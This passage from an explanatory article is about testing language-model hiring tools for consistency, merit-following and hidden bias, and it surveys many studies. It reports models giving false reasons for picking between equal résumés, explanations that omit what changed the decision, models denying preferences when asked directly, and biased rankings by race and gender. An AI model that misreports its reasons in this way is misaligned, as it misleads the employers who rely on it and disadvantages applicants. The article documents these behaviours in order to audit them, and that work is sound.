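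A perfectly consistent ranking is less likely to arise by chance when there are more applicants. With ten, a judge who flipped a coin to choose between each pair would produce one about once in 9.7 million runs.

Rankings of real résumés have agreed fairly well between runs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) had a range of AI tools rate résumés three times. It measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, equals 1 for identical rankings. Two tools reached at least 0.90, and most of the others fell in the range the study calls good. Several tools kept the résumés in a similar order even when the scores changed, so comparing only the scores would have underestimated how stable the rankings were.

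### Results from housing and emergency care

Pokharel and colleagues had models compare pairs of homeless households and pairs of emergency patients, rather than job applicants. The models decided which household was more vulnerable, using assessments from St. Louis, and which patient a hospital should see first. The housing data covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and the hospital data covered 500 patients.

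The tests used versions of three small models, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, each with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). In each run, the model was asked about a random 40% of the possible pairs.

| Data | Coefficient: DeepSeek | Coefficient: Llama | Coefficient: Qwen | Tau: DeepSeek | Tau: Llama | Tau: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.839 | 0.929 | middle | 0.853 | 0.898 | highest |
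| Families | 0.815 | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.930 |
| Young people | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Emergency patients | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.819 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.897 |

*Results from Pokharel and colleagues. The coefficient is the average of two runs, and tau compares the rankings from those runs. "Middle" and "highest" are Qwen's places among the three models.*

All of the coefficients are far above the value expected by chance, which is close to zero for groups this large. They correspond to about 2% to 5% of triads being circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

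Llama always had the highest coefficient and Qwen always had the highest tau, which the researchers take as evidence that the two measures are independent in practice. The table supports this only partly. Qwen's lead in tau was clear for families but 0.002 or less for young people and emergency patients, where a third run could easily change the order. Llama's lead in the coefficient is larger and convincing.

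The number of comparisons also affects the two measures differently. In a simulation with 30 items, the researchers kept the judge the same and changed only the share of pairs it compared. The estimated coefficient stayed at about 0.86. When both runs used the same comparisons, tau rose from about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs to 1 with all of them. A tester who gets a high coefficient and a low tau may only need to ask about more pairs.

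On the real data, the coefficient barely changed as the researchers added more people. They therefore recommend starting by comparing all 435 pairs of about 30 cases, which takes little computation and shows how often a model's choices contradict each other.

They also warn that their measures "cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way". A model that always ranked white applicants above equally qualified Black ones, and kept a fixed order within each group, would score 1 on both measures. The measures can show that a model has a preference, but the tester has to find out what the model prefers and whether that preference is fair.

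Consistency is not a reliable sign of accuracy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* compared models' rankings of texts with human labels and found that models that more often gave the same verdict whichever text came first were not significantly more accurate. Consistency and accuracy were strongly related only for pairs far apart in quality.

### Stable orders with other causes

A model may repeat the same order for reasons unrelated to the applicants. Suppose the company always lists its five applicants alphabetically, and the model always picks the first name in each pair. Allison wins four times, Emily three, Kristen twice, Lakisha once and Tanisha never. The coefficient is 1, and every run gives the same order. Because the three white names come first in the alphabet, the result also looks like racial bias.

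Asking about each pair in both orders would reveal whether the model's choice depends on which applicant is listed first. Pokharel and colleagues chose the order at random for each comparison, which also prevents a fixed listing order from creating a ranking.

An identical second run at temperature zero adds almost no evidence either, because the answers hardly vary. The odds of 1 in 1,024 apply only if the model could have chosen differently. The tester should reword the instructions, use several postings for similar jobs and move the names between résumés. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) uses tau to compare the ranking of a set of résumés before and after changes that leave the applicants' competence the same.

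In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that such changes can matter a great deal. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in pairs that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judged 600 pairs at temperature zero.

The researchers varied four parts of the task: whether the models compared the letters or rated them separately; whether the scale had four, five or six points; whether the models played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach; and whether they gave reasons first. Each change significantly altered the models' preferences on at least three of the six cultural dimensions. Repeating one version of the task would not have revealed this.

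An order that survives all these changes may still reflect the five particular names rather than race. Suppose a model gives each name a fixed score that has nothing to do with race. There would still be a one in ten chance of Lakisha and Tanisha taking the bottom two places, because five names form ten pairs and each pair is equally likely to end up there. More runs would not rule this out, since the model would produce the same order every time.

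Using more names would make it easier to distinguish racial bias from preferences for particular names that are unrelated to race. With ten Black names and ten white ones, such unrelated preferences would put all ten Black names at the bottom only once in 184,756 cases. A real bias would rarely separate the groups so completely, so the tester should compare the two groups' average ranks and treat each name, rather than each run, as one observation.

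### Turning choices into scores

With 100 names, there are 4,950 pairs, and testing all of them in both orders with several postings soon becomes expensive. Testers can instead ask about some of the pairs and estimate a score for each profile. The most common way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

P is the probability that the language model picks profile i over profile j, and θ (theta) is a profile's score. Profile i has a 50% chance of being picked if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if its score is higher by 2. In Rozado's hiring experiment, women were picked 56.9% of the time, so their score would be higher by about 0.28. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Only the differences between scores matter, so researchers usually set the average score to zero.

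The Thurstone model works similarly, but it assumes that a profile's appeal varies from one comparison to the next around an average μ (mu), with a spread of σ (sigma):

P(i beats j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

The function Φ (phi) converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. Each profile has its own spread, so the model can represent one that sometimes does very well and sometimes very badly.

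Both methods produce scores from any set of choices, including coin flips. To check whether the scores mean anything, researchers leave out some choices, calculate scores from the rest and use them to predict the choices they left out. For coin flips, the predictions would be right about half the time.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) did this for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The models chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. On average, the scores predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices, and the lowest figure for any model in any area was 88.9%.

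Some of these choices were probably easy to predict because the outcomes differed in how many people or animals would be saved. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy was 92.1% for policies, which involved no such numbers. Choices between equally qualified applicants should be much harder to predict. If scores based only on applicants' names could predict a model's held-out choices much better than chance, that would be strong evidence of a preference.

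Scores that predict which profile a model will choose may still poorly measure how strongly it prefers that profile. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by giving six models a description of a person's preferences and asking how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

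The answers should match. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, it should also estimate that the traveller would become indifferent if the better flight's price rose by $50. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements that averaging over repeated answers did not remove. They also point out that a ranking can have no circles even when the sizes of the differences make no sense. A tester should therefore be careful about converting scores into statements such as "a Black name hurts an applicant as much as having two fewer years of experience".

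### Exchange rates between human lives

*Utility Engineering* calculated exchange rates of this kind for human lives. Its researchers first had 23 language models choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and then fitted a Thurstone model to the choices. For the largest language models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triads were circular, which would correspond to a coefficient above 0.96 for a list that long.

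They then used outcomes that combined a number with a group, such as a number of lives in a particular country. For each group, they fitted a curve to show how the score U rose with the number N:

U = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers at which their curves reach the same score. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The researchers report that asking a model directly about such a preference may produce a denial.

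The logarithm makes these rates easy to misread. If the curves for two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the difference in *b* divided by *a*. The rate can therefore be high because the model responds strongly to the country or weakly to the number of lives. A rate of ten to one means that changing the country affects the score as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. If the model hardly responds to the number, both effects could be small.

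Khan and colleagues objected that the original test had forced GPT-4o to choose. They asked it to compare lives from the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored the same. On a four-point scale with no middle, some countries again scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues concluded that the preferences came largely from how the researchers asked.

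Their experiment is good evidence against the claim that GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, but weaker evidence that the model has no bias at all. The acceptable answer is obvious when a model is asked whether lives in different countries are worth the same. A model that treats groups equally in an obvious comparison may not do so in a disguised one, as Lukk found with charitable aid.

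An employer with one vacancy also has to choose between candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that models did not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, even when they had that option.

The forced order may change with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different deployment contexts, so a ranking from a general survey of a model's values may not reappear in a hiring tool.

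### Several orders in one model

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models treat circular triads as random mistakes around a single order. But a model that switches between several orders, each free of contradictions, can also produce them. Suppose it uses these three equally often:

- Allison, Emily, Tanisha
- Emily, Tanisha, Allison
- Tanisha, Allison, Emily

Allison ranks above Emily in two of the three orders, Emily ranks above Tanisha in two, and Tanisha ranks above Allison in two. The combined choices form a cycle, even though none of the individual orders contains one.

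Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for signs of this in seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four areas: which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

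If a model ranks applicants in one fixed order and makes independent random mistakes, its choices should follow a rule. When it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than random mistakes could explain in nearly every combination of model and task. They also broke it when the researchers analyzed one wording and one listing order at a time.

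Chawla and colleagues then fitted a version of Bradley–Terry that allows up to five sets of scores. In most cases, this version predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single set did, and it improved predictions most for the runaway car and the half-lives. For the car, the effective number of orders, which gives less weight to orders a model rarely uses, ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

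The orders don't necessarily represent different values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd in two of its orders and 41st in the one it used most. That looks more like confusion about Denver than a difference of opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that related mistakes could produce some of the same patterns and that they have no independent check on the orders they inferred.

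If hiring models behave this way, an average score could hide how they treat applicants. A model that usually ranks Lakisha first under one order and last under another might give her an average score close to everyone else's, but a real applicant gets only one of those results. Testers should check how much a profile's rank varies before reporting that the average shows no preference.

### Preferences and other behaviour

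A model that consistently chooses one outcome over another won't necessarily work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with the preferences they had measured. They told each model that it was in a competition to write an essay, a grant abstract, a technical incident report or a translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Judges then compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

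The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance (the 95% interval was 48.7% to 53.6%). Entries written with an instruction stressing the importance of a good performance won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written from the same prompt without it, so the models were able to do better work. Quality also fell when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries written with no outcome attached.

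*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in economic games. Preferences estimated from direct questions did not accurately predict what the models did in the games. The most consistent discrepancy was in how much money the models won for themselves.

A biased ranking can still do harm despite these results, because employers rely on the model to choose between applicants. An applicant it ranks last may lose the interview whether or not the model would make an effort on anyone's behalf. But the results limit what a tester can infer from a ranking about the rest of a tool's work. If a model consistently ranks Allison above Lakisha, the tester still has to check separately whether it also writes Lakisha a weaker summary or asks her harder interview questions.

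## Testing whether the ranking follows merit

A model can rank applicants the same way in every run and still put weaker ones first. To test whether a ranking follows merit, a tester needs applicants whose correct order is clear in advance. Real applicants rarely have a clear order, because one often has the better degree and another has longer experience. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by writing pairs in which one applicant has all of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

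### Building applicants with a known order

The researchers collected 186 job descriptions for 25 job titles, most of them in technology, and processed each in four steps:

1. Split the job description into required and preferred qualifications.
2. Write a base résumé that meets every requirement and has none of the preferred qualifications.
3. Remove *k* randomly chosen requirements to create a weaker applicant, or add *k* preferred qualifications to create a stronger one, where *k* is 1, 2 or 3.
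4. Copy the base résumé, reword the copy without changing its qualifications, and give the two versions different signals of race and gender.

The researchers made unequal pairs of résumés by adding or removing qualifications, and equal pairs by rewording. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote some of the résumés, in case a model favoured its own text. The researchers read 80 pairs and removed four with errors. They then showed the pairs to nine models, which could pick either applicant or decline to choose.

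Criterion validity measures whether the model responds to qualifications:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified applicant / all unequal pairs

Discriminant validity measures whether it ignores everything else:

discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declines to choose / all equal pairs

Suppose the building-supplies company's posting for a clerk also lists a preference for experience with accounting software. The tester writes 50 unequal pairs, in which only one applicant has that experience, and 50 equal pairs, each with one white name and one Black name. In the unequal pairs, the model picks the better-qualified applicant 40 times, picks the other twice and declines to choose 8 times. Its criterion validity is 40/50, or 0.80. In the equal pairs, it declines 30 times, picks the white name 14 times and the Black name 6 times, so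 its discriminant validity is 30/50, or 0.60.

Merit can't explain any of the 20 choices in the equal pairs, but coin flips would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time. So the tester has good evidence that the model chooses when it should decline, but not yet that it favours white names.

### Results for nine models

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Share of errors that were refusals | Discriminant validity |
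|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 88% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 84% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 94% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% | 96% |

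*Results from Castleman and colleagues. The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude wrote and the higher one for résumés that Gemini wrote. Discriminant validity is for software engineering jobs.*

Most models did well when the applicants differed by three qualifications, but even the best models made mistakes when the applicants differed by only one. The harder test is probably closer to what an employer needs, since applicants near a cutoff tend to resemble each other.

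Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest scores for pairs one qualification apart, no better than chance, but nearly all of its errors were refusals to choose. For software engineering jobs, it picked the better applicant in 72% of unequal pairs, declined to choose in 26% and picked the weaker one in only 2%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same criterion validity, 74%, but picked the weaker applicant in 14% of pairs. An employer who passes undecided cases to a recruiter would be much better off with Llama 3.3 70B, but that advantage would disappear if the hiring tool treated a refusal as a rejection.

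Many models still chose one applicant when both were equally qualified. Some of their explanations described the qualifications as equal but gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting when the two résumés had similar layouts.

When the models had to choose, they selected white men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. Gao and colleagues found the same lean in most models released since 2023. When the models could decline, the gap depended on how the résumés signalled identity. With names alone, the models wrongly picked white men in 10% of cases and the other groups in 11% or 12%. With awards and memberships, they wrongly picked white men in 14% of cases and the other groups in 22% to 25%.

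The awards may exaggerate the difference. One template named a national association of professionals from the applicant's own group. Awards from associations of Black or women professionals are familiar, but an award from an association of white professionals would look odd to many readers. If the white men's résumés used that template, some of the models may have reacted to the strange award.

### Passing one test and failing the other

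Both measures depend on how readily a model picks a candidate. A model that always picked someone would have a discriminant validity of 0, however good its judgment, while one that always declined would have a discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0.

Real models fall between these extremes. Suppose a model picks an applicant only when its estimate of the difference between the two exceeds some threshold. With a low threshold, the model will respond to a single missing qualification, but it may also respond to a reworded sentence or a name. A high threshold will stop it from responding to the name, and sometimes to the qualification too. In software engineering, Gemma 3 12B behaves as if its threshold were low, with a criterion validity of 96% and a discriminant validity of 37%. Llama 3.3 70B behaves as if its threshold were high, with a criterion validity of 72% and a discriminant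 validity of 96%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both measures, so a model that tells applicants apart more accurately can largely avoid the trade-off.

The wording of the prompt can move the threshold. When the researchers rephrased the prompt by hand, Gemma's criterion validity fell to 69% and its discriminant validity rose to 89%. They describe their results as similar across prompts, and the average changes were small: criterion validity fell by 6 points and discriminant validity rose by 7. But the two prompts lead to opposite conclusions about Gemma's main weakness, so a tester should use the exact prompt the employer will use.

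Castleman and colleagues describe good scores on their test as necessary but not sufficient. Synthetic résumés are tidier than real ones, and when they built the pairs from real résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of 9 points, mostly because the models declined more often.

The method also gives every qualification the same weight, which makes some of the "errors" debatable. In one pair, the résumés differed only in a sentence in the opening summary claiming technical curiosity and a passion for new technology. Six of nine models declined to choose, and many employers would do the same, since anyone can claim to be curious. Such cases are rare, as only about 1% of the changes appeared solely in the opening summary. In another pair, the job asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One applicant had a computer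 science degree and the other listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose, which the researchers counted as a mistake, but the applicant without a degree may have met the requirement through experience.

### Attributes whose relevance is disputed

Before building such pairs, the employer must decide whether disputed attributes, such as school, career gaps, home address or native language, count as relevant.

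In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether an applicant's college affects how models score their résumé. They took 400 job-résumé pairs across 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each, varying the applicant's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models, the newest from 2024, scored how well each résumé matched the job from 1 to 10.

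An applicant's college affected scores in more occupations than race or gender did. It had an effect in 20% of occupations in Llama 3 and 40% in Llama 3.1, although names had no measurable average effect in either model. These percentages count effects of any size. In Llama 3.1, replacing an Ivy League university with a historically Black or women's college changed the score by less than 0.035 points on average. Any average difference that historically Black colleges made in that model was in their favour. Larger effects in individual occupations could still have cancelled out in these averages.

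Attending a women's college also indicates an applicant's gender, and attending a historically Black college suggests their race. If the employer lets the model weigh the college, the model can respond to gender and race too.

The tester can narrow such disputes by asking what the employer takes an attribute to indicate, then making both applicants equal in that respect. If the employer worries that a career gap means outdated skills, both applicants can have the same recent certificate. If the employer worries that applicants from some locations will be late, both can live half an hour from the office, one in a richer neighbourhood and the other in a poorer one. If the concern is language ability, both can list the same score on the same language test. If the model still favours one applicant, the employer's reason doesn't explain the preference.

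In Castleman and colleagues' results, the models' tendency to disfavor white men was weaker or reversed for a sales job that required German, even though the applicants in each pair had the same qualifications. The models may have treated a white name as a sign of better German.

### How much weight each attribute gets

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated the weights that Gemini 2.0 Flash gives to many attributes at once. The researchers work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace that uses the model. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers, covering every combination of the attributes they chose, and paired each with 16 projects. The model rated each developer's chance of getting the job from 0 to 10.

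| Difference from an ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the client requires presence | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's offer | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Available only part-time | −0.09* |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
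| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002* |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001* |

*Average effects found by Hoffmann and colleagues. An asterisk marks an effect that could be chance.*

Most of the large weights are easy to defend, but the penalty for charging too little is harder to justify. In one explanation, the model wrote that a low rate might indicate limited experience. The profile already stated the developer's experience, so the model may have been penalising inexperience twice. It may also have penalised people who charged less because they needed the work.

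An average effect near zero can hide different standards for different groups. An Arabic name lowered the score of a developer who matched the project perfectly by 0.026 points, but it also reduced the penalty for too little experience by 0.071 points. Both effects are small compared with the 2.25-point penalty. The results also depend on the occupation. When the researchers repeated the test with web content writers, most of whom are women on this platform, women's names significantly lowered the score.

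Hoffmann and colleagues then had the model rank developers in groups of three. Skills became by far the most important factor, experience and reputation mattered less, and names, education and former employers mattered more. This makes sense if the model uses minor details to separate applicants who are otherwise close, as Rozado's models seem to have done when they had to choose between two similar résumés.

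The evidence for this shift is preliminary, however. The researchers reported each weight as a share of the total, so the share for names could rise just because the weight on experience fell. The comparison also doesn't show whom the names helped, because the researchers discarded the direction of each effect. Finally, the paper repeats the scoring prompt where it should print the ranking prompt, so readers can't check what the model had to do.

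*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave five racial groups nearly identical average scores, from 4.29 to 4.36. When it ranked one applicant from each group, white applicants had an average rank of 2.0 and Native American applicants 3.7. The applicants in each list had different résumés, so differences in résumé quality may explain some of this gap.

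### Separating qualifications from proxies

A name swap keeps qualifications equal, but real applicants may also differ in education and experience. If a tool selects more men than women, the employer needs to know how much of the gap comes from qualifications and how much from proxies, which are details that reveal a person's group without indicating merit.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to separate the two. They used US population data to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, in which education, experience, names and home states varied with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers. Seven models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the gap between two groups into three parts:

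total gap = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

The researchers counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. To find the effect through qualifications, they estimated how the average score would change if women had men's education and experience but kept their own names and states. They repeated the estimate with men's names and states, then averaged the two. For the effect through proxies, they changed names and states while keeping qualifications the same, and they counted whatever remained as the direct effect.

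Suppose men score 3 points higher than women on average. If 2.5 of those points come from experience and 0.5 from names, most of the gap reflects something the employer may have a good reason to value. If the figures are reversed, the gap is mostly bias.

Yu and colleagues analysed 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format, and race or gender. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 of them, only qualifications did in six, and only proxies did in another six. In six combinations, the direct effect and the combined effect of qualifications and proxies nearly cancelled, so an employer who compared only average scores would have seen no problem.

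The direct effect is the hardest part to interpret. It was significant in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé neither stated the applicant's group nor included a photo. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the group from other details, such as the name, and used it. But if a model infers gender from a name, the effect runs through the name and should count as a proxy effect. Some of the direct effect may instead come from the estimation. First names are so closely tied to gender that the data contain very few men with typically female names, so it is hard to estimate how the models would score them. The researchers also haven't yet tested whether their method can recover a bias they deliberately built into a model.

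Someone also has to decide which attributes count as qualifications, and Yu and colleagues describe their division as only one plausible choice. If women have fewer years of experience because they took time off to raise children, this method counts the resulting gap as a difference in qualifications. An employer who considers such career breaks irrelevant would want to count it as bias.

### Real applications without a known order

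*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Each included a résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded answers to interview questions. GPT-3.5 rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

If the district had advanced only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have passed more often than white applicants, but a cutoff of 4 would have reversed this. Both estimates were imprecise, and neither could show whether the model was biased, because nobody knew which applicants were better qualified. From an informal inspection, the researchers thought the ratings looked sensible, since the top-rated applicants generally had more experience and gave more polished answers.

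To isolate the effect of identity, the researchers made eight versions of every application with different names and pronouns. To keep differences between schools from affecting the results, they replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the models slightly favoured women and applicants who weren't white. According to the supplement, which covers 11 models, the differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points and were largest at the strictest cutoffs.

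The experiment shows that signals of identity affected the ratings, but it does not show whether the models recommended good teachers. Removing names and pronouns from the original applications did not settle that question. The groups' relative success barely changed, and a statistical model could still predict race and gender from what was left, so any remaining gap could reflect qualifications, proxies for race and gender, or both.

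### Human ratings, past hires and job performance

When the correct order isn't built into the applications, a tester needs an outside standard of merit, such as expert judgment. In *Can AI Judge You?*, experts mostly agreed with the intended order of merit, which supports the constructed résumés. But experts can share the biases the tester is looking for, and they may put little effort into judging invented applicants. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a way to make recruiters answer carefully. The recruiters would know the profiles were invented, but their answers would determine which real freelancers the platform recommended to them. The researchers haven't yet run this experiment.

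Another test compares a model's choices with past hiring decisions. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, using about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared its product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models. They counted a candidate as successful if, for example, the employer had invited the person to an on-site interview or made an offer.

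They measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Match Score reached 0.85, and the best general-purpose models reached 0.77. Match Score also had more equal selection rates across racial groups. They compared these rates using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. Match Score's lowest ratio by race was 0.957, while the highest among the general-purpose models was 0.809.

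This is a vendor's study of its own product, and its design favours that product. Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, so it had learned to predict the kind of decision the study used as the correct answer, while the other models received only a prompt. If recruiters could see Match Score's ratings when they decided whom to interview, the tool may also have influenced the decisions used to grade it.

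The impact ratios are also hard to interpret. The candidates weren't matched on merit, so unequal selection rates could reflect different qualifications. The researchers also reported the lowest ratio among seven racial groups, some of which may have been small. Even if a model treated all seven equally, chance would push the lowest ratio below 1.

The AUC also depends heavily on which cases count as correct. GPT-4o scored about 0.90 on Iso and colleagues' pairings of jobs and résumés, but 0.76 on Eightfold's data. The difference is weak evidence about GPT-4o's judgment, because the datasets came from different sources and used different criteria to label success.

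Past decisions are a poor standard of merit mainly because they include the employer's own biases. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the names carried no information about merit, yet employers called back more of the applicants with white names. A tool that used only names, ranking every white name above every Black one, would have an AUC of about 0.55 on those callbacks. A fair tool that ignored names would lose that advantage and appear less accurate.

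A tool that learns from such decisions can also learn the bias. Anzenberg and colleagues mention a well-known 2018 case in which an Amazon model that ranked résumés had learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Past decisions also depend on things unrelated to merit, such as how many vacancies there were and whether a good applicant had already accepted another job.

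Later job performance is closer to what an employer wants to predict, but the employer observes it only for the people it hired. If an earlier screening process wrongly rejected people with career gaps, the employer will have no performance records to reveal the mistake. The records may also understate the value of a skill that nearly everyone hired already had. If managers rate performance, their biases affect the ratings. An employer could learn more by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants its tool rejects, with interviewers who don't know what the tool recommended.

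## Finding preferences nobody listed and the model does not state

Even well-written pairs of résumés can miss a bias, because they vary only the attributes the tester thought of. A test of names, schools and career gaps doesn't show how the model treats applicants who speak Spanish, or who had a chatbot polish their résumé. The model's explanations may not reveal these biases either, because they can leave out whatever changed its decision.

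Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems in *Biases in the Blind Spot* by having language models propose the attributes, edit the résumés and check the explanations.

### An automated search

For their hiring test, they took 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's experiments and one software engineering job at Meta. The model under test explained its reasoning and then decided whether to interview the applicant. The search for attributes that changed its decisions had six steps:

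1. Sort the résumés into ten groups with similar content and take three from each.
2. Show those 30 résumés to another model, OpenAI's o3, and ask what might sway a biased reader. This model sees none of the decisions.
3. Have a third model write two versions of each résumé, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it. Discard attributes whose edits change too much else.
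4. Have the model under test judge the original résumés. Drop any attribute it already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its explanations.
5. Have it judge both versions of about 200 résumés, then of larger batches. After each batch, drop attributes that it cites in more than 30% of the discordant pairs.
6. Stop testing an attribute when the evidence is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming clear.

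The last step needs care, because a tester who checks the results repeatedly gets more chances of a false alarm. The researchers therefore made the significance threshold much stricter early in the test:

threshold = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

Here t is the share of the résumés tested so far, and Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the Thurstone model. The value z is how many standard errors from zero the result must be at the end of the test. For GPT-4.1, 76 attributes reached this stage, so the Bonferroni correction set the final threshold at 0.05 / 76, or 0.00066, which makes z about 3.4. Halfway through the résumés, the p-value had to be below about 0.0000014.

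The researchers simulated the rest of the test and dropped an attribute if it had less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the requests.

### What counts as an unstated bias

An attribute counts as an unstated bias if it changes the model's decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other, according to McNemar's test, and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differ.

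Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés with and without a line about speaking Spanish. In 70 pairs it advances only the version with the line, and in 30 it advances only the version without it. The gap is 4 percentage points and McNemar's statistic is 39² / 100, or 15.2, which would pass even the corrected threshold for GPT-4.1. This would be an unstated bias if the model gave Spanish as a reason in 12 of those 100 pairs, but the search would drop the attribute if the model did so in 45.

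An explanation that only repeats that the applicant speaks Spanish does not count as citing it, but one that says Spanish is not a factor does. The second rule seems too generous. A model that called an applicant's name irrelevant but favoured it anyway would stay off the list, although its explanation would be more misleading than one that didn't mention the name.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, even one based on something relevant to the job, and they leave the user to judge whether the effect is legitimate.

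### Results for seven models

| Model | Lean toward women (points) | Lean toward Black applicants (points) | Attributes dropped because the model cited them (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 73 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | 65 |

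*Unstated biases in hiring found by Arcuschin and colleagues. A range covers several ways of signalling the same attribute, such as a first name or a pronoun. A dash means that the search reported no unstated bias, which is not the same as no effect.*

Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured Black applicants, the same direction that Gao and colleagues found in most models released since 2023. The search had some help in finding gender and race, because o3 was instructed to pay special attention to protected attributes.

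The one other finding is better evidence that the method can detect unexpected preferences. QwQ-32B advanced applicants 4.0 points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job description did not ask for any language. An employer might still value the skill, and some of the edits also added experience translating documents.

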